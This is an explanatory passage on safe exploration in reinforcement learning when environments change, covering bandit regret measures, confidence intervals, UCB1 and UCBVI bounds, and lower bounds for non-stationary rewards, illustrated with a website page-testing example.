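# Safe exploration by learning agents when the environment changes

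## The learning problem and its measures of loss, change and safety

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing the resulting rewards. The program can learn which actions are good only by trying them, and some trials cost money or do harm. Researchers have devised algorithms that provably limit these losses, but the classical proofs assume that the environment does not change.

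Real environments often break that assumption. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, give the examples of radio channels whose availability shifts and website visitors whose taste in news changes. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, give higher-stakes examples: cars in changing weather and traffic, and automated medical care for patients whose behaviour changes. In these settings, a system that fails to adapt can quickly breach its safety limits.

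### The bandit model and the need to explore

The simplest formal version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with different, unknown payoffs. The learner has K actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and sees only that reward. In the basic model, each arm has a fixed reward distribution, and each play draws a reward independently from it.

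The running example is a company that wants more clicks on its website's landing page. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation for a fictional firm called Zonlex. Each visitor is a round and each candidate page is an arm. A click gives a reward of 1 and no click gives 0, so a page's mean reward is its click probability. Page A, the default, has a mean reward of 0.5, page B has 0.6 and page C has 0.4. The company knows page A well from years of use but knows nothing about the other two.

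Suppose the company follows a greedy rule, showing each page once and then always showing the page with the highest click rate so far. The probability that page B gets no click from its first visitor is 0.4, and the probability that at least one other page gets a click from its first visitor is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Both happen with probability 0.28. B then has a click rate of zero, while some other page has a rate that can shrink but never reach zero. The greedy rule therefore never shows B again, and the company loses at least 0.1 expected clicks on every later visitor. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the same failure for any small fixed number of initial trials.

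Exploring forever, by showing each page to a third of the visitors, also loses 0.1 clicks per visitor on average. A good algorithm has to keep trying pages while its estimates of them are uncertain and stop as the estimates become more certain. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms do this by playing the arm with the highest estimated mean plus a margin for uncertainty.

An arm's gap is the best mean reward minus its own, which is 0.1 for A, zero for B and 0.2 for C. Static regret is the expected reward the learner loses compared with always playing the single best arm. When nothing changes, it equals the sum of each arm's gap times its expected number of plays. If A gets 200 of the first 1,000 visitors, B 700 and C 100, the loss is 200 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.2 = 40 clicks. In this theory, a learner succeeds when its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average loss per visitor then tends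 to zero.

### Static and dynamic regret

Now let pages B and C trade places halfway through 10,000 visitors, say because an advertising campaign brings in a different public.

| Page | Visitors 1–5,000 | Visitors 5,001–10,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (default) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Best page of the moment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Showing any single page to everybody earns 5,000 expected clicks, so a learner that always shows page A has zero static regret, as does one that always shows C. But showing B for the first half and C for the second would have earned 6,000. Dynamic regret is the expected reward lost compared with playing the best arm at each moment, and for both learners it is 1,000 clicks.

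Write μₜ(a) for the mean reward of arm a in round t, aₜ for the arm that the learner plays, and E for the expected value. Then:

Static regret = maxₐ Σₜ μₜ(a) − E[Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)]

Dynamic regret = Σₜ maxₐ μₜ(a) − E[Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)]

The last term is the same in both lines, so the difference between the two regrets depends only on the environment. This difference is never negative, so dynamic regret is always at least as large as static regret, as *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) notes. The difference can also grow in proportion to T. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) make this point in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* to criticize the older practice of measuring learners against the best single action in hindsight. Here, a learner that tracked every change perfectly would have a static regret of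 minus 1,000, even though regret is supposed to measure loss.

A company might settle for any page above, say, 0.45 instead of always seeking the best one. Satisficing regret counts only the shortfall below such a threshold. If some page clears the threshold and nothing changes, a learner can keep its total regret below a constant however long the site runs. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that such a constant bound is impossible in general once changes may come at unknown times.

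### Confidence intervals

How many visitors does it take to tell page B from page A? A confidence interval is a range around a measured average, wide enough that the true mean lies inside it with a stated high probability. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the width. For the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 with mean μ, and any ε > 0,

P(|average − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Set the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ, solve for ε, and the half-width of the interval is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

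With δ = 5% and 100 visitors, the half-width is 0.136. If B draws 60 clicks from those 100 visitors, its interval runs from 0.464 to 0.736, and the company cannot conclude that B is better than A. Halving the half-width takes four times as many visitors, and the company needs 738 on each page to reduce it to 0.05, where intervals centred on 0.5 and 0.6 stop overlapping.

Bandit proofs need many intervals to hold at once, so they use a much smaller δ that falls as T grows. Slivkins uses a half-width of √(2 ln T / n), which gives a failure probability of at most 2/T⁴ per interval. *A Framework for Adapting Offline Algorithms to Solve Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2023) uses intervals half as wide, which raises this bound to 2/T. Such choices change the constants in a regret bound, which is one reason to be careful when comparing constants across papers.

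The inequality does not apply directly to a learner that chooses its own samples, because its choices can depend on earlier rewards. If it plays an arm a third time only when the first two rewards were zero, the number of plays depends on the rewards, and the rewards are no longer independent given that number. Slivkins imagines each arm's rewards written on a tape in advance and requires the interval to hold at every position on every tape. The chance that at least one interval fails is then at most 2/T², provided there are fewer arms than rounds.

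A moving mean is a worse problem. If page B had received all 10,000 visitors in the table above, its average would settle near 0.5 with a half-width of only 0.014 (again at δ = 5%), even though B's click probability was never 0.5.

### Markov decision processes

In a bandit, the page that one visitor sees does not affect the next visitor. When actions have later effects, the usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in every state, and an episode is one run of a fixed number of steps. On the website, an episode could be one visitor's session, with the current page and the contents of the basket as the state. A constrained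 MDP (CMDP) adds safety costs and a limit on them, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that stay within the limit. An MDP also has more parts that can change than a bandit does. Ding and Lavaei let the rewards, the safety measurements and the transition probabilities all differ from one episode to the next. Mistakes in an MDP can also have lasting effects. A robot at the bottom of a ravine cannot get back out, yet conventional algorithms assume that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

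### Two measures of change

If every mean could change by any amount in every round, past data would be useless, so the analysis has to assume some limit on change. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) cites a 2015 result that worst-case bounds on dynamic regret are infeasible without such a limit. The bandit literature mostly uses two measures of change.

One measure of change is the number of moments when at least one arm's mean changes. An environment is piecewise-stationary if it stays constant between a limited number of abrupt changes. Garivier and Moulines count these breakpoints, while other authors count the constant segments, which gives a number one higher.

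The other is the variation budget of Besbes and colleagues, a cap V on the total movement of the means:

Σₜ maxₐ |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)| ≤ V

The variation budget counts the largest change in any one arm at each step, rather than the sum of changes over all arms. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) associates the number of changes with abrupt switches and the variation budget with gradual drift, though the variation budget covers both kinds of change.

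In the table above, B falls by 0.2 and C rises by 0.2 at the same instant, which counts as one change and a variation of 0.2. If B instead falls evenly from 0.6 to 0.4 over all 10,000 visitors while C rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the variation is still 0.2, but the number of changes is 9,999. A guarantee that depends on having few changes is useless under this drift, even though the drift is arguably gentler than the jump. Showing page A to everybody gives a dynamic regret of 1,000 clicks under the jump and only about 500 under the drift.

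Two problems with equal variation can therefore differ in difficulty. Neither the number of changes nor the variation shows whether the best choice has changed. If page C alone dropped from 0.4 to 0.2, that would count as one change and a variation of 0.2, yet B would remain the best page throughout. Some researchers therefore also track changes in the best choice. *Bandits in Flux* calls a measure of this kind the path length, and Ding and Lavaei add up the changes in the optimal policy from episode to episode. A limit on one kind of measure does not imply a limit on the other.

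Both papers assume that the learner knows its measures of change, or at least upper bounds on them, in advance. In practice, a company seldom knows how much its visitors' tastes will change next year. Algorithms that do not need this knowledge are called prior-free.

### Three safety requirements

Suppose also that 2% of visitors complain about page A, 8% about B and 3% about C, and that the company sets a limit of 5%. This limit forbids different things depending on the kind of requirement.

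The strictest kind of requirement forbids every unsafe action. The learner then can't show page B even to the first visitor, and has to establish that the page is unsafe without showing it. Wachi and colleagues distinguish two versions of this requirement. In one, the expected cost of each step must stay within the limit, which suits complaint rates. In the other, the actual cost must stay within the limit with probability 1, which suits a drone near a wall. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes requirements at every step as significantly harder to meet than limits on a total, since the policy must stay inside the safe region under every random outcome. Engineers often enforce requirements at every step with an external safety filter.

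A limit on total cost over time is more lenient. Five per cent of 10,000 visitors is 500 complaints, and the company can stay within that by showing B to half of them and A to the rest (400 + 100). It gets 5,500 expected clicks, against 5,000 from page A alone. The order of the pages doesn't affect the total. If B goes first, complaints are 150 above the allowance after 5,000 visitors, and showing A to the second half cancels the excess. The constraint violation summed over time is zero if rounds under the limit offset rounds over it, and 150 if only the rounds over the limit count.

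Ding and Lavaei give two reasons for using the offsetting sum. First, supply chains and energy systems mainly need to balance over the long run. Second, a learner facing unknown, changing constraints may be unable to meet them in every episode. The first reason is sound where it applies. The second concerns only what a learner can achieve, and would not make up for harm to a patient in an early episode.

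A softer form of the ban on unsafe actions caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. A limit on total cost can enforce that cap if the cost counts unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number at 0.01 caps the probability at 1%. But capping the probability at 1% does not cap the expected number at 0.01, because a robot that enters an unsafe state in 1% of episodes and then stays there for 50 steps has an expected count of 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitable cumulative limit can imply the probabilistic one, though the two are not equivalent.

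The third requirement is that the learner never fall too far behind a baseline, which is an action or policy already in use and trusted. In Wu and colleagues' version, the learner's expected earnings must at every moment be at least 1 − α times what the default arm would have earned by then. With α = 10%, the website must average at least 0.45 clicks per visitor at all times. The first visitor therefore has to see page A, because an untested page might earn nothing. The requirement protects only revenue, so page B passes easily despite its complaints, and page C would fail if everybody saw it, even though it draws few complaints.

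### Three senses of "budget"

"Budget" has three unrelated meanings in this field. One is the variation budget, defined above, which describes the environment and which the learner cannot control. Another is the exploration budget, the amount of reward the learner may lose on trials. It equals the learner's accumulated reward minus the required share of the baseline's reward. Wu and colleagues call it simply the budget.

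The feedback budget caps the number of rounds in which the learner may observe its reward. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, motivate the cap with users who tire of rating recommendations and human annotators who must be paid. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) applies such a cap to a system that chooses which language model should answer each prompt. On the website, with a feedback budget of 1,000 over 10,000 visitors, the company would still earn every click but would learn the outcome for only one visitor in ten.

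Li and Li's analysis uses two of these budgets, one for variation and one for feedback. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on dynamic regret scales with the cube root of the ratio of the variation budget to the feedback budget, so eight times the variation doubles the bound if the feedback stays the same. A company that expects its visitors' tastes to change twice as much must observe twice as many outcomes to keep the same guarantee.

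## How upper confidence bounds limit regret when nothing changes

If reward distributions stay fixed, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to the order of log T. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) achieves this with upper confidence bounds, but only in the limit as T grows, and the bounds are generally hard to compute. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) presents a much simpler algorithm, UCB1, and proves a regret guarantee that holds for every T.

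### The UCB1 algorithm

UCB1 begins by playing each arm once. From then on it computes an index for every arm and plays the arm with the highest one:

index = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has played the arm. The square root is the margin for uncertainty. It shrinks when the learner plays the arm and grows slowly while the learner plays others.

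Suppose the website has had 100 visitors, with these results:

| Page | Visitors | Clicks | Click rate | Margin | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (default) | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| B | 45 | 27 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.18 |

UCB1 shows the next visitor page C, even though C has the lowest click rate, because C has had the fewest visitors and sample sizes matter more than clicks at this stage. The growing margin also corrects the greedy rule's mistake. If page B's first visitor doesn't click, B's index keeps rising while the company shows other pages, until UCB1 selects B again.

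### Proof of the logarithmic bound

Δ(a) is the gap of arm a, and N(a) is the number of times the learner plays it in T rounds. Regret is the sum of Δ(a) · E[N(a)] over all arms, so we can bound it by showing that the learner rarely plays each bad arm.

Take a bad arm a with true mean μ(a), and let μ\* be the mean of the best arm. After t rounds the learner has played arm a n times, with average reward x(a), and the best arm m times, with average reward x\*. If it now plays arm a, that arm's index must be at least as high as the best arm's:

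x(a) + √(2 ln t / n) ≥ x\* + √(2 ln t / m)

This can happen only if at least one of three things is true:

- The learner overestimates the bad arm: x(a) ≥ μ(a) + √(2 ln t / n)
- The learner underestimates the best arm: x\* ≤ μ\* − √(2 ln t / m)
- The bad arm has too few samples: Δ(a) < 2√(2 ln t / n)

To see why, suppose all three are false. The best arm's index is then above μ\*. Since the gap is at least twice the bad arm's margin, μ\* is at least μ(a) + 2√(2 ln t / n). The bad arm's index is below this value, because x(a) is less than one margin above μ(a). So the best arm has the higher index, and the learner would not have played arm a.

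Hoeffding's inequality limits the two estimation errors. Its one-sided form puts the probability that an average of n rewards errs by ε or more in a given direction at no more than exp(−2nε²). With ε equal to the margin, this is exp(−4 ln t) = 1/t⁴. Since n and m depend on past rewards, the proof has to cover every value they could take. There are at most t² pairs of values, and each contributes at most 2/t⁴, which gives 2/t² for the round. Over all rounds these add up to at most

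2 (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/3 ≈ 3.3

Estimation errors therefore cause only 3.3 expected plays of the bad arm, however long the learner runs. This number stays finite because the logarithm makes the margin grow with t. If the margin didn't grow, the failure probability would be the same in every round, and the sum of these probabilities would grow without limit.

Counting takes care of the remaining case. The bad arm has too few samples only while n is below 8 ln t / Δ(a)², which is never more than 8 ln T / Δ(a)². Every play raises n by one, so this case can account for at most 8 ln T / Δ(a)² + 1 plays. Together,

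E[N(a)] ≤ 8 ln T / Δ(a)² + 1 + π²/3

Multiplying by the gaps and adding up the bad arms gives the theorem of Auer and colleagues:

Regret ≤ 8 ln T · Σ 1/Δ(a) + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ(a)

The 8 comes from the width of the margin. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the smaller margin √(3 ln t / 2n), which has a failure probability of 1/t³ per interval. This reduces the 8 to a 6, and a slightly more careful count of the intervals keeps the total at π²/3.

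### The guarantee for the website

The gaps are 0.1 for page A and 0.2 for page C, so Σ 1/Δ(a) is 10 + 5 = 15 and the guarantee is at most 120 ln T + 1.3 lost clicks.

| Visitors | UCB1 guarantee | Loss from always showing A | Loss from always showing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1,100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,660 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The last column gives the regret from always showing page C, which is the worst possible policy, so no learner can exceed it. With a hundred times as many visitors, this limit grows a hundredfold, while the guarantee grows by half.

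The guarantee is weak at 10,000 visitors because its limit on lost clicks is above the 1,000 that the company would lose by never trying a new page. The limit remains above the loss from that policy until about 11,200 visitors. At 10,000 visitors, the counting step allows up to 7,368 showings of page A and 1,842 of page C, which together are 92% of the traffic, compared with 1.4% at a million visitors.

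UCB1 usually does better than this guarantee. The proof allows for a bad arm whose average is a full margin too high, but most averages are close to the true mean. Once page B has had enough visitors to make its margin negligible, it has the higher upper bound as soon as page A's margin falls below 0.1. That takes about 2 ln T / Δ² showings of page A rather than 8 ln T / Δ². By this rough calculation, the loss over a million visitors is about 415 clicks, a quarter of the guarantee.

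Even that is more exploration than many problems need. Auer and colleagues ran several algorithms on seven simulated problems with two or ten arms, for 100,000 plays each, and averaged the results over 100 runs. UCB1-Tuned, a variant that adjusts the margin to the observed variance of the rewards, did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of these tests, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. For rewards like clicks on page A, where the variance is about 1/4, the tuned margin is at most √(ln t / 4n). Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees only that each interval's failure probability is at most 1/√t, and the sum of these bounds over rounds no longer converges.

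They also tested a rule that plays a random arm with a probability that falls as 1/t and otherwise plays the arm with the best average. This rule nearly always performed best when its parameters were tuned to the problem, but its performance usually worsened quickly when they were not. Its guarantee also requires a known lower limit on the smallest gap, which a company testing new pages wouldn't have.

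### A bound that does not depend on the gaps

The logarithmic bound weakens as the gaps shrink. For two pages whose click probabilities differ by 0.001, it allows a loss of about 110,500 clicks over a million visitors, even though showing everyone the worse page would lose only 1,000. A smaller gap makes the arms harder to tell apart, but it also reduces the loss from each wrong choice.

With a single bad arm, the loss is at most ΔT and at most about 8 ln T / Δ. The smaller of these limits is largest when they are equal, at a gap of Δ = √(8 ln T / T), which is 0.086 for 10,000 visitors. Page A's gap of 0.1 is close to this, which is one reason the website's guarantee is so weak at 10,000 visitors.

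Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reasoning to K arms by splitting them at a threshold gap D. The arms with gaps below D share at most T plays, so together they cost at most DT. Each of the other arms costs at most 8 ln T / D plus a constant. With UCB1's constants,

Regret ≤ DT + 8K ln T / D + (1 + π²/3) K

Choosing D = √(8K ln T / T) makes the first two terms equal and gives

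Regret ≤ 4√(2KT ln T) + 4.3K

This bound is of order √(KT log T) and holds whatever the gaps are, so the company can calculate it without knowing them. For the website, it is about 2,990 at 10,000 visitors, which is worse than the trivial limit, and about 36,400 at a million, which is far looser than the logarithmic bound.

No algorithm can guarantee worst-case regret of lower order than √(KT), so UCB1 is within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015) describes MOSS, an algorithm that removes this factor and has a bound of 25√(KT). Because the constant is so large, the MOSS bound is smaller than the UCB1 bound only after roughly 300 million rounds.

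### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Could a cleverer algorithm do better than logarithmic regret? Lai and Robbins proved that it could not, provided that it works on every problem of the given type. The condition is necessary because, as Slivkins points out, an algorithm that always plays the same arm has zero regret whenever that arm happens to be the best. Lai and Robbins therefore consider only algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T in every environment. For any such algorithm and any bad arm a,

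lim inf E[N(a)] / ln T ≥ 1 / I(μ(a), μ\*) as T → ∞

where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly data from one distribution rule out another. For clicks it is

I(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The proof compares the real website with an imaginary one that differs only in page A's click probability, which is raised to slightly above 0.6. This makes A the best page on the imaginary site. An algorithm that works on every site must show A to almost all visitors there, so the probability that A gets only a few hundred visitors out of a million must be tiny, close to the order of 1/T.

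The learner can tell which of the two sites it is on only from the clicks of page A's visitors. After n visitors to A, their clicks are typically about exp(n · I) times as probable on the real site as on the imaginary one. With I(0.5, 0.6) = 0.0204, this ratio is about 450 after 300 visitors and reaches a million after 677. If the learner often stopped showing A on the real site after only 300 visitors to A, it would also stop that early on the imaginary site with a probability of very roughly 1 in 450. Each time, it would miss the best page for almost the whole run, so its expected regret there would grow in proportion to T. To avoid this, the learner has to keep showing A until the ratio reaches about T, which takes ln T / I visitors to A.

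For the website, the lower bound on regret is

(0.1 / 0.0204 + 0.2 / 0.0811) ln T ≈ 7.4 ln T

The coefficient in the UCB1 guarantee is 120, about 16 times the 7.4 in the lower bound. At a million visitors, 7.4 ln T is about 102 clicks, but the lower-bound theorem concerns the limit as T grows, so this isn't a strict minimum for that number of visitors. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) notes that later UCB algorithms with finer confidence bounds can reach the optimal constant.

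The theorem also matters for safety, because it implies that no learner that succeeds in every environment can entirely stop trying arms it estimates to be inferior. Better algorithms can reduce the number of these trials, but that number must still grow with log T.

### Optimism in Markov decision processes

UCB1 acts as if every arm were as good as the data plausibly allow. This principle, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, also works for problems other than bandits. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) reduces it to a short lemma. If every true mean lies inside its confidence interval, the chosen arm's upper bound is at least as high as the best arm's mean, so the loss in that round is at most the width of the chosen arm's interval. The loss can be large only when the interval is wide, and in that case the learner gains information by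 playing the arm.

In an MDP the learner also has to find out where its actions lead. The UCRL2 algorithm (Jaksch and colleagues, 2010) puts confidence sets around the transition probabilities and rewards, then follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable MDP within those sets. UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017), instead adds an optimistic bonus to its estimate of each action's value.

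UCBVI estimates each transition probability by the share of past visits that led to a given next state. Before every episode it works backwards from the last step. For state s and action a at step h, it computes

Q(s, a, h) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h + 1) + bonus

where r is the reward, P is the estimated transition probability and V is the highest Q-value available in the next state. The learner then takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state it reaches. The simpler version of the algorithm uses a bonus of 7HL/√n, where H is the number of steps in an episode, n is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s, and L is a logarithmic factor. UCBVI caps Q at H, the highest possible total reward, and gives this value to every action it has not tried. A promising but unexplored part of the MDP therefore raises the values of the actions that lead to it,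 and the learner goes there to look.

With S states, A actions per state and T steps in total, this version's regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

20HL√(SAT) + 250H²S²AL², with L = ln(5HSAT/δ)

Azar and colleagues assume that the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and that every episode has the same known length. A second version of UCBVI, with a bonus based on the variance of the next state's value, has regret of order √(HSAT) for large T, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. UCRL2's bound is of order HS√(AT), which is larger by a factor of √(HS). The extra √S arises because UCRL2 has to estimate a whole distribution over S next states for each action, while UCBVI only has to estimate the average value of the next state.

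The bounds for MDPs take many episodes to become informative. Suppose a visitor's session on the website has five steps, with ten states and three actions, and let δ be 5%. The explicit bound above then exceeds the maximum possible regret, one unit per step, until about 550 million sessions have passed. Most of the excess comes from the second term, which hardly grows with T but has a very large constant. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a later algorithm, which it calls MVP, attains the optimal order for any number of episodes, so the long delay is not inherent in the problem.

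### Total loss and the harm of a single trial

A regret bound limits the total loss but not the harm of any one trial. A regret of 1,000 could mean that 10,000 visitors each lost a tenth of a click, or that 1,000 patients each lost the entire benefit of a treatment. UCB1 plays every arm at least once, however dangerous. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, even a fatal outcome adds at most 1 to the regret. Regret also excludes any harm that the reward doesn't measure. On the website, UCB1 would settle on page B even though that page exceeds the company's limit on complaints.

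The UCB1 bound also concerns an average over many possible runs. Burtini and colleagues warn that runs can vary widely, and that this matters most in medicine and finance. Their example is a player who tries two slot machines five times each and then stays forever with whichever did better. If the machines were pages A and B, this player would settle on the worse page about 38% of the time, counting ties as coin tosses. Over 10,000 visitors the expected regret would be about 380 clicks, but an actual run would lose either about 1,000 clicks or almost none.

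### Where the proof uses stationarity

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality on the assumption that each arm's mean reward is fixed. All of an arm's past rewards count equally towards its average, and the margin shrinks as if they were all evidence about the arm's present mean. Auer and colleagues point out that the rewards don't have to be independent, as long as each has the same expected value given the arm's earlier rewards. If that expected value changes over time, the failure probability of 1/t⁴ no longer holds.

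The proof also assumes that the best arm stays the same. It compares each bad arm with a single mean μ\* and multiplies the number of times that arm was played by a single gap. If pages B and C swap means, C's gap falls from 0.2 to zero and B's rises from zero to 0.2. The company's dynamic regret then depends on when it showed each page as well as how many times.

Finally, the counting step relies on the learner being able to leave a rejected arm almost unplayed. This keeps regret low in a constant environment, since an arm that was inferior after 2,000 trials is still inferior a million rounds later. By the rough calculation above, page C gets about 50 ln t of the first t visitors. After 10,000 visitors UCB1 shows it about once in 200 visits, and after a million about once in 20,000. If page C improved at that point, the company would have very little data to detect the change.

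UCBVI relies on the same assumptions. It pools transitions from all past episodes, its regret is measured against one optimal policy, and it rarely returns to states that have proved poor. Auer and colleagues named dropping the stationarity assumption as a possible extension of their work. Garivier and Moulines prove that an algorithm with logarithmic regret when rewards are constant cannot guarantee regret of a smaller order than T / log T once rewards can change at breakpoints.

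## The least regret any algorithm must suffer when rewards change

UCB1 rarely tries inferior arms, and Garivier and Moulines generalize from this to a lower bound on regret for any algorithm. The less regret an algorithm has when rewards stay the same, the more it must have in some environment where they change.

### How a neglected arm can improve unnoticed

Suppose the website has its usual click probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the T visitors are split into blocks of τ visitors each. In one block, picked at random, page C's click probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, which makes C the best page by δ = 0.2. The probability returns to 0.4 after that block. The learner doesn't know that the change will happen or in which block.

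Suppose that on the unchanged site the learner would show page C to n visitors on average over the whole run. The proof limits what those visitors can reveal:

- An average block contains nτ/T showings of page C, and no other page's visitors carry any information about the change.
- Each showing contributes α = I(0.4, 0.8) = 0.38 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the changed and unchanged sites, so an average block contributes αnτ/T.
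- Pinsker's inequality says that if the divergence between two situations is D, no event's probability differs between them by more than √(D/2). The learner shows page C between 0 and τ times in a block, so the change can raise the expected number of showings by at most τ√(αnτ/2T).
- The learner loses at least δ on every visitor in the changed block who does not see page C.

Together these give

Regret with the change ≥ δτ (1 − n/T − √(αnτ/2T))

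A longer block costs the learner more if it misses the change, but also gives it more chances to notice. If we ignore the small term n/T, the right-hand side is largest at τ = 8T/(9αn), where the square root equals 2/3. The learner then misses at least a third of the block:

Regret with the change ≥ (8/27) · δT / (αn)

On the unchanged site, every showing of page C costs its gap Δ = 0.2, so n is at most the regret there divided by Δ. Substituting this gives the theorem:

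(regret with the change) × (regret without it) ≥ CT, where C = (8/27) · δΔ/α

The theorem requires n to be neither tiny nor comparable with T, and it also holds for learners that randomize.

Instead of 8/27, the 2008 version of the paper has the constant 32/27, and the published version, *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (2011), has 2/3. Working through the maximization in the two printed proofs gives 16/27 and 8/27, respectively. The 2011 proof is sounder because it uses Pinsker's inequality, where the 2008 proof used a bound smaller by a factor of √2. The constant does not affect how the regret grows with T.

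### The price of logarithmic regret

If a learner's regret on the unchanged site is logarithmic, the theorem gives the T/log T limit from the end of the previous section. By the earlier rough calculation, UCB1 shows page C to about 50 ln T visitors. Another learner could show page C the same number of times but spread those showings evenly over the run.

| Visitors | Showings of page C | Length of the worst block | Least regret with the change |
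|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 691 | about 3,370 | about 225 |
| 100,000,000 | 921 | about 253,000 | about 16,800 |

With a hundred times as many visitors, the learner makes only a third more showings, and its unavoidable loss grows 75-fold.

UCB1 does worse than this because it shows page C less and less often over the run. It shows page C an average of about 0.5 times to the last 10,000 of a million visitors. If page C improves for exactly those visitors, there is a probability of about one half or more that UCB1 never shows them the page, and its expected loss is at least about 1,000 clicks, compared with about 415 over the entire run without a change. The average is also about 0.5 for the last 1% of a longer run, so by this rough calculation UCB1's worst-case loss grows in proportion to T.

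The theorem also limits algorithms that explore more. Since the product of the two regrets is at least CT, at least one of them must be √(CT) or more. For these click probabilities C is about 0.031, so no learner can keep both regrets below about 176 clicks over a million visitors, or below about 1,760 over a hundred million. To keep both regrets of order √T, a learner has to show page C about √T times, even if page C never improves. Where trials can do harm, this continued exploration is also a safety risk.

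The worst-case bound for constant environments is also of order √T, but only because the gaps in its hardest problems shrink as T grows. With the gaps fixed, as in Garivier and Moulines, two changes in the rewards are enough to raise the best achievable growth of regret from log T to √T.

### A simulation with two changes

Garivier and Moulines also simulated UCB1 on three arms over 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 had a mean reward of 0.5 and arm 2 had 0.3 throughout. Arm 3's mean was 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it was 0.9. UCB1 had the lowest regret at first and reacted very quickly when arm 3 improved. After arm 3's mean fell back to 0.4, UCB1 took a very long time to return to arm 1.

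This version of UCB1 uses a margin of √(ln t / 2n), half as wide as the one in the previous section. If every arm's rewards match their mean, arm 3 has had about 210 plays by round 3,000, and UCB1 still plays it about once every 40 rounds. After arm 3 improves, its next play will probably give a reward of 1. That raises arm 3's average by about 0.003 and narrows its margin by only a tenth as much, so UCB1 plays it again. After about 50 such plays, arm 3's average overtakes arm 1's.

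At round 5,000, arm 3 has about 2,000 plays at a mean of 0.9, and their total reward is about 800 more than it would be at a mean of 0.5. Each further play at 0.4 reduces this excess by only 0.1, so the average would take about 8,000 plays to fall to 0.5. Arm 3's poor rewards before round 3,000 and the wider margin on arm 1 reduce this to roughly 6,300 plays, but only 5,000 rounds remain. By this calculation, UCB1 is still playing arm 3 at the end, and the delay adds about 500 to its regret.

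The learner reacted slowly for a different reason from the one in the lower bound. It played arm 3 in nearly every round after the change and had plenty of evidence that the arm had become worse, but it averaged this evidence with 2,000 out-of-date rewards. Giving less weight to old rewards would fix this without additional trials. Two UCB variants that do so, covered in the next section, lost much less time in the same simulation, though they had the advantage of parameters tuned to the length of the run and the number of changes.

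The quick reaction also depended on the improvement coming early. After a million rounds without change, an improvement lasting 2,000 rounds would probably go unnoticed.

In a second simulation, one arm's expected reward stayed at 0.5 while the other's moved smoothly up and down between 0.1 and 0.9. UCB1 failed to identify which arm was currently better. Gradual change like this calls for a regret bound that doesn't depend on the number of breakpoints.

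### The minimax rate for a variation budget

The minimax regret is the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee. For a variation budget V between 1/K and T/K, Besbes and colleagues prove that the minimax dynamic regret is of order

(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

up to a factor that is logarithmic in the number of arms K. An algorithm that regularly restarts attains this rate.

The proof of the lower bound again divides time into blocks, now of D rounds each. In every block, one arm has a mean reward of 1/2 + ε and all the others have 1/2. The good arm is drawn afresh at random at the start of each block, so what the learner found out in earlier blocks doesn't help it. Two constraints determine how much regret this environment can cause.

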